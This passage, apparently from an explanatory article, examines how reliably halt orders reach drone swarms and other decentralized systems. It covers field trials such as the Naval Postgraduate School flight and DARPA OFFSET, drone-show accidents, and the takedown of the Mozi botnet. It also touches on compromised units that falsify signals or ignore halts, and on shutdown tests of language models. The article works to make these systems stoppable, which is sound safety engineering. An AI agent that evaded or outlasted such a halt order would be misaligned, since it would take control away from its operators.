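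Many drones must broadcast a remote identification signal that gives their identity and position. This signal is less independent than radar because it comes from the drone itself, and compromised software may be able to falsify the position or switch the signal off. A missing signal is therefore little evidence that a drone has stopped, but receiving one from a drone that has reported landing is a good reason to investigate.

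A camera gives the clearest evidence if the drones land in the open, preferably in marked rows where a person can count them. The operator should use a separate camera, not one on a drone being counted. A picture of 100 motionless drones shows only that they have stopped for now. A compromised drone could take off again a minute later, so somebody still has to remove the batteries.

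## What field trials and real shutdowns have shown

Several research teams have flown large swarms outdoors, and in 2023 somebody shut down most of a peer-to-peer network of hijacked devices. These cases include no measurements of how many units a halt order reached under jamming or through hostile relays, but they do show other things that can go wrong, sometimes before the operator sends the order.

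### Fifty aircraft in the air

In 2015, the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes how two people ran the swarm, one watching for faults and the other giving commands. Commands often went out as a single broadcast to many or all aircraft. The commands travelled over an ad hoc Wi-Fi network, in which devices exchange messages directly, without an access point.

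Each aircraft also broadcast its position ten times a second, and the others recorded how many of these packets they received:

| Time since first launch | Aircraft launched | Packets received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | Mostly 6 to 10 per second between any two aircraft |
| 9 minutes | 15 | Good links within the air group and within the ground group, but poor links between them |
| 15 minutes | 25 | Almost nothing between air and ground |
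| 28 minutes | 50 | Weak links between the two groups of 25, which flew in separate areas |

The weak links between the two flying groups would probably not have stopped a halt order. If a link delivers one packet in ten at random and the sender repeats the order ten times a second, the order arrives after about a second on average. Poor communication between air and ground is a more serious problem. A landed drone that keeps its radio on can, in principle, relay the order to drones still flying, but in this swarm the flying drones would have received almost nothing from it.

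Stronger transmissions might help. Aircraft on the ground transmitted Wi-Fi at 10 milliwatts, and each raised its power to 100 milliwatts when it detected its own launch. Chung and colleagues list transmit power, distance and antenna orientation among the factors that need further study. A halted drone should stay at full power, and the operator could keep one aircraft flying as a relay until the others have landed. The packet counts cover only traffic between aircraft, so a ground station with a better antenna may have had better links.

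### Landing one at a time

All 50 aircraft landed one at a time at the same spot, so halting the whole swarm this way would be slow. They had taken off an average of 33.5 seconds apart. If they landed at the same rate, the last would touch down about 27 minutes after the first.

The batteries lasted about 50 minutes, so the landing order would matter too. If the operator ordered a halt just as the fiftieth aircraft took off, the first would already have been flying for 27 minutes. It would have to be among the first to land, because landing last would mean flying for about 55 minutes in total.

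A landing queue also requires the aircraft to agree again, because two must not both decide that they are next. The operator can avoid this by giving every aircraft a landing slot before launch, much as the school gave each one its own altitude, 15 metres from the next. If each slot is a fixed time after the order was issued, an aircraft that misses the order just leaves a gap in the queue, whereas an aircraft that waits for the one ahead of it to land could wait forever.

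An operator who can't wait 27 minutes would have to bring the aircraft down wherever they are. The school kept the aircraft small and light partly to limit the harm in an accident, but a 2.5-kilogram aircraft cruising at 18 metres per second still has about 400 joules of kinetic energy.

The fifth aircraft to launch behaved erratically, so the team manually took it out of the formation and landed it, then launched a 51st to keep 50 in the air. Every aircraft had two extra radios for emergencies and debugging, one for manual piloting and one that communicated directly with the autopilot. The second bypassed the computer that ran the swarm software, so it could still work if that computer failed.

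Each of the two radios controlled only one aircraft at a time. In the team's earlier experiments, operators using conventional controls could not manage more than five or six aircraft at once. Manual control is therefore a good way to remove one faulty aircraft, but it can't halt a swarm of 50.

Once the faulty aircraft was down, the crew switched it off, and its packet count fell to zero, as it would have after a crash. A recovery crew could confirm landings without the swarm's radios by scanning each aircraft's electronic tag, which the school's launcher already read before take-off. The scans would show which aircraft were still missing.

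### One operator and 174 vehicles

In November 2021, two teams brought larger swarms to Fort Campbell for the final trial of OFFSET, the DARPA programme behind RISE and CCAST. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the teams operated more than 300 vehicles together. One RISE operator commanded 174 vehicles, made up of 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots.

By then, RISE was using its mesh and the team's own messaging software. This software could resend lost messages, but Taranta and colleagues deliberately made it slow to do so, to keep requests from flooding the network when communications were bad:

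- After its last message, a sender waits 30 seconds before announcing the latest message number.
- A receiver that notices a missing message may wait up to two seconds before requesting it.
- It waits ten seconds before repeating the request, and gives up after three tries.

These settings are sensible for routine traffic but bad for a halt order. If the operator sends the order once and then nothing else, a drone that misses it won't detect the loss for 30 seconds. At ten metres per second, it could fly 300 metres in that time.

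If half of all messages are lost, about 50 drones in a swarm of 100 would miss the first copy of a halt order. When a drone requests the missed order, the request and the reply both get through only a quarter of the time, so three requests all fail with probability 0.75³, or 42%. About 20 drones would therefore never receive the order and would keep flying, although retransmissions by the radios themselves might reduce this number. The operator should keep repeating the order instead of relying on drones to notice that they missed it.

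The RISE radios formed a decentralized mesh, but the operator's commands still passed through a central program, which turned them into tasks for individual vehicles. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not command the swarm if this program failed or lost contact with a vehicle. They planned to run it on the vehicles instead.

An earlier trial tested a task-sharing system from Heron Systems that let vehicles take on tasks from one another when they were out of contact with the operator. Because this keeps a mission going during a communications failure, the vehicles should also accept a signed halt order from one another. Otherwise, a group that is cut off can keep receiving new tasks with no way to receive an order to stop.

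The separate emergency channel bypassed both the mesh and the task program, but it could stop only the aircraft, not the 90 ground robots that made up more than half of the swarm. Leaving ground robots off the channel may be acceptable for backpack-sized rovers that a person can catch and switch off, but not for heavy vehicles. Taranta and colleagues do not report how many aircraft obeyed the emergency stop in any test. The operator's screen might not have shown this reliably either, because an aircraft that landed behind a wall could appear as "unknown".

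RISE also had a gentler command called "Safe Land", which sent aircraft with low batteries to a clear spot nearby. During the final trial, the team decided these aircraft should land near a recovery point instead. They rewrote the command and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than 70 aircraft. Such quick changes are useful in an experiment, but an emergency stop would need far more testing.

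### A recall delayed by six minutes

The other OFFSET team, led by Raytheon BBN, used a single LTE base station, similar to a mobile phone mast. Raytheon's application to US regulators describes up to 250 vehicles connected to this fixed station, which transmits to them on a band only five megahertz wide. A jammer near the vehicles could therefore concentrate all its power on that band.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that each vehicle needed a direct line of sight to the station. A central program, the dispatcher, passed on commands and told the vehicles where the others were. A drone behind a building could therefore lose contact with both its operator and its neighbours.

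*OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021) lists the commands available in this system, including "Stop", "Stop/Estop", "Land In Place" and "Return To Launch", but doesn't explain how the emergency stop reached the vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) says commands travelled through the dispatcher and the LTE network, and mentions no separate emergency channel. The operator often used "Stop" just to clear a traffic jam before giving a vehicle a new destination.

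On 17 November 2021, this system failed when the team urgently needed to recall some of its aircraft. Wind gusts reached 28 miles per hour, and the LTE network had needed repeated restarts. At 13:31, the operator launched a mission with 71 aircraft and 10 ground robots available. The operator's display was receiving no position reports. Almost immediately, quadcopters of one older model began to fall.

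Team members asked the operator to recall the quadcopters, but the operator could not issue commands until the position reports returned. Changing a communication port on the operator's system fixed the display, and the operator began trying to recall them at 13:37, six minutes after launch. The quadcopters typically flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.

The launch command had got through, so the radio link may not have been the main problem. An emergency stop should therefore work even when the operator's display is blank, preferably through a physical button with its own transmitter. The stop command should go to every vehicle at once, because the operator may be unable to see or select individual ones.

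The recall might not have saved the falling aircraft. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted these aircraft beyond their configured limit, and that their software then stopped correcting. An aircraft in that state can receive a command but not carry it out. The aircraft still flying normally would have had to return through the same wind, so landing where they were might have been safer.

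The next day, the team lost contact with its vehicles at about 14:35 and had to reset part of the LTE network, which also meant restarting the dispatcher and every vehicle. Such a restart is possible on a launch pad but not in flight. The team restarted the vehicles on the pad at 14:42, then had to repeat the process twice in the next 25 minutes.

Each aircraft returned automatically when its battery ran low, so one that lost its connection did not continue its mission indefinitely. But an aircraft that had just taken off might continue for most of its 10-to-20-minute flight before turning back, whereas an expiring permit would have ended its mission much sooner.

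Even when the network was working, the operator's information could be out of date. One operator recalled position reports arriving at least half a minute late and said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at ten metres per second could be 300 metres from where it appeared on the display. The operator also wore a virtual reality headset in a room without a view of the swarm. Safety spotters outside communicated by walkie-talkie, and the researcher beside the operator relayed messages that needed a response. Each person in this chain could delay an emergency stop.

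The three systems handled emergencies very differently:

| | Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | Northrop Grumman, 2021 | Raytheon BBN, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest physical swarm | 50 aircraft flying together | 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots | 110 aircraft and 30 ground robots in the launch area |
| Ordinary commands | Broadcast over ad hoc Wi-Fi | Mesh radios | One LTE base station |
| Emergency path | Two extra radios on each aircraft | One separate channel for aircraft | None described |
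| What the emergency path could stop | One aircraft at a time | All aircraft at once | Not applicable |

### A halt built into the game

OFFSET's war game did include a kind of working halt. Small Bluetooth devices around the training site represented bombs and enemy fighters. A vehicle that came too close could be "neutralized" and would then stop its mission. Neutralized aircraft flew back and landed, while ground robots drove to a "medic" device if the swarm had found one.

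On 16 November, the Raytheon BBN team prepared 91 vehicles for a demonstration. Within minutes, the game neutralized many of the vehicles the team launched. The operator could still move a neutralized vehicle but could not send it back on its mission until a medic had revived it. To revive the aircraft, a person had to wait for many of them to land and then walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device.

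A real halt could use the same rule for restarting, so that a late or forged radio message could not relaunch a landed drone while people were standing beside it. The game is much weaker evidence about whether a shutdown order would get through, because each device affected only nearby vehicles, no relay had to pass on an order, and nobody was trying to block the signal.

### When every drone comes home

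An order to return can cause accidents even if every drone receives it. Brown and Adams studied congestion in the Raytheon BBN swarm, whose drones returned to their launch points. The team left five metres between vehicles in the launch area, but satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres, so a returning drone could end up over its neighbour's landing spot.

A drone that found its path blocked hovered while it looked for another route, which used more power than flying forwards. A drone returning because of a low battery might not be able to wait long. Reserving more battery for a landing queue would make returns safer but shorten every mission.

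Flying at different heights helped only a little. Each aircraft in the final trial picked a random height between 25 and 50 metres. With 100 aircraft, neighbouring heights would be about 25 centimetres apart on average, so the aircraft would still have to avoid one another horizontally. The Naval Postgraduate School's 15-metre vertical spacing was much safer, but 25 aircraft took up about 360 metres of height.

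An LTE network failure would make a mass return even more dangerous, because the drones relied on the dispatcher to learn one another's positions. Landing in place avoids sending 100 drones towards one small area, though some may come down on roads or roofs. Landing in place is probably the better default if the drones are spread out over open ground.

### Failures at drone shows

Drone shows have central control and usually good radio links, so they avoid many of the problems of a decentralized swarm, but they can still fail on a large scale. In July 2023, a show over the harbour in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones. Australia's transport safety investigators found that the wind had exceeded the drones' limits. As with the falling quadcopters at Fort Campbell, a better radio link would not have helped a drone that could not hold its position.

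In Orlando in December 2024, a drone from a holiday show struck a seven-year-old boy, who then needed heart surgery. US investigators reported that the show was aligned about seven degrees off the plan, which brought the drones closer to the audience. A boundary check based on the show's position might not detect such an error, because the boundary would shift with the show. The operator should set the boundary around the audience separately, so that one mistake can't move both. Each drone can then stop at the boundary without waiting for someone to see the danger and send an order.

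### The end of the Mozi botnet

The largest real shutdown of a decentralized system involved Mozi, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices such as home routers and video recorders. The devices shared instructions peer to peer, so police had no central server to seize. Chinese police had reportedly arrested Mozi's creators by 2021, but the botnet kept spreading.

The security company ESET saw Mozi's activity collapse in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. In late September, it found a message telling the devices to download and install an update. Someone had signed the message with the correct private key and sent it eight times. ESET suspected either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate.

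The update worked well as a halt order. It stopped the original Mozi program and took its place on the device, so restarting the device would not bring the old program back. It also disabled some services, such as remote login, and blocked access to several network ports. One version contacted an outside server, probably so the sender could count the devices that had installed it.

Mozi is weaker evidence that peers can reliably relay a halt order. The message lacked the usual format of Mozi's peer-to-peer traffic, so the sender may have contacted the devices directly. The devices were also on the ordinary internet, with no jamming, and each had to download the update after receiving the message. A drone should carry its stopping software from the start, because a poor link that can deliver a short order may not be able to deliver a new program.

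ESET measured the drop in Mozi's activity, but that drop doesn't show exactly how many devices installed the update, because devices that were switched off at the time would also have been inactive. The update ended Mozi's attacks, but the replacement program kept its foothold on the devices, so whoever controlled it might have been able to use them again.

The sender shut down the botnet in India about a week before shutting it down in China. A gradual shutdown can reveal a faulty update before it reaches every device. Operators of software agents could stage a planned halt the same way, but in an emergency they would have to stop all the agents at once.

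### The test that is still missing

A few smaller experiments each tested part of the problem. The Army's kill-switch tests measured whether a stop command arrived, but without a jammer or any relays. The robots that shared a data table over poor outdoor links lost many messages, but nobody was deliberately causing the losses. Experiments with hostile robots measured whether the honest ones could agree or exclude the attackers, not whether a halt order got past them. Shutdown tests of language models generally measure whether a model obeys an instruction it has definitely received.

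A team could begin a direct test with 100 radios placed around a training site instead of 100 flying drones. Each radio would have a small light in place of motors. The team would set some radios, chosen at random, to drop, delay or alter the halt order, then send the order while a jammer was running. Each radio would record when the order arrived and when its light went out. The team would collect these records by hand and compare them with the confirmations the operator received.

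Jamming usually requires official permission, but a team can begin by programming the radios to discard messages. Dropping messages independently at random would make this test too easy. A more realistic test would replay recorded losses, such as those from the 50-aircraft flight, in which whole groups lost contact together. The team should then repeat the test in the air, because the links between flying and landed drones may be the weakest.

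The team would have to repeat the halt many times, because the results from 100 radios in a single test aren't independent. One jammer or bad relay can affect many of them. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of halts reach every uncompromised unit under the same conditions, the team would need 59 complete successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At ten minutes per halt, the tests would take about ten hours.
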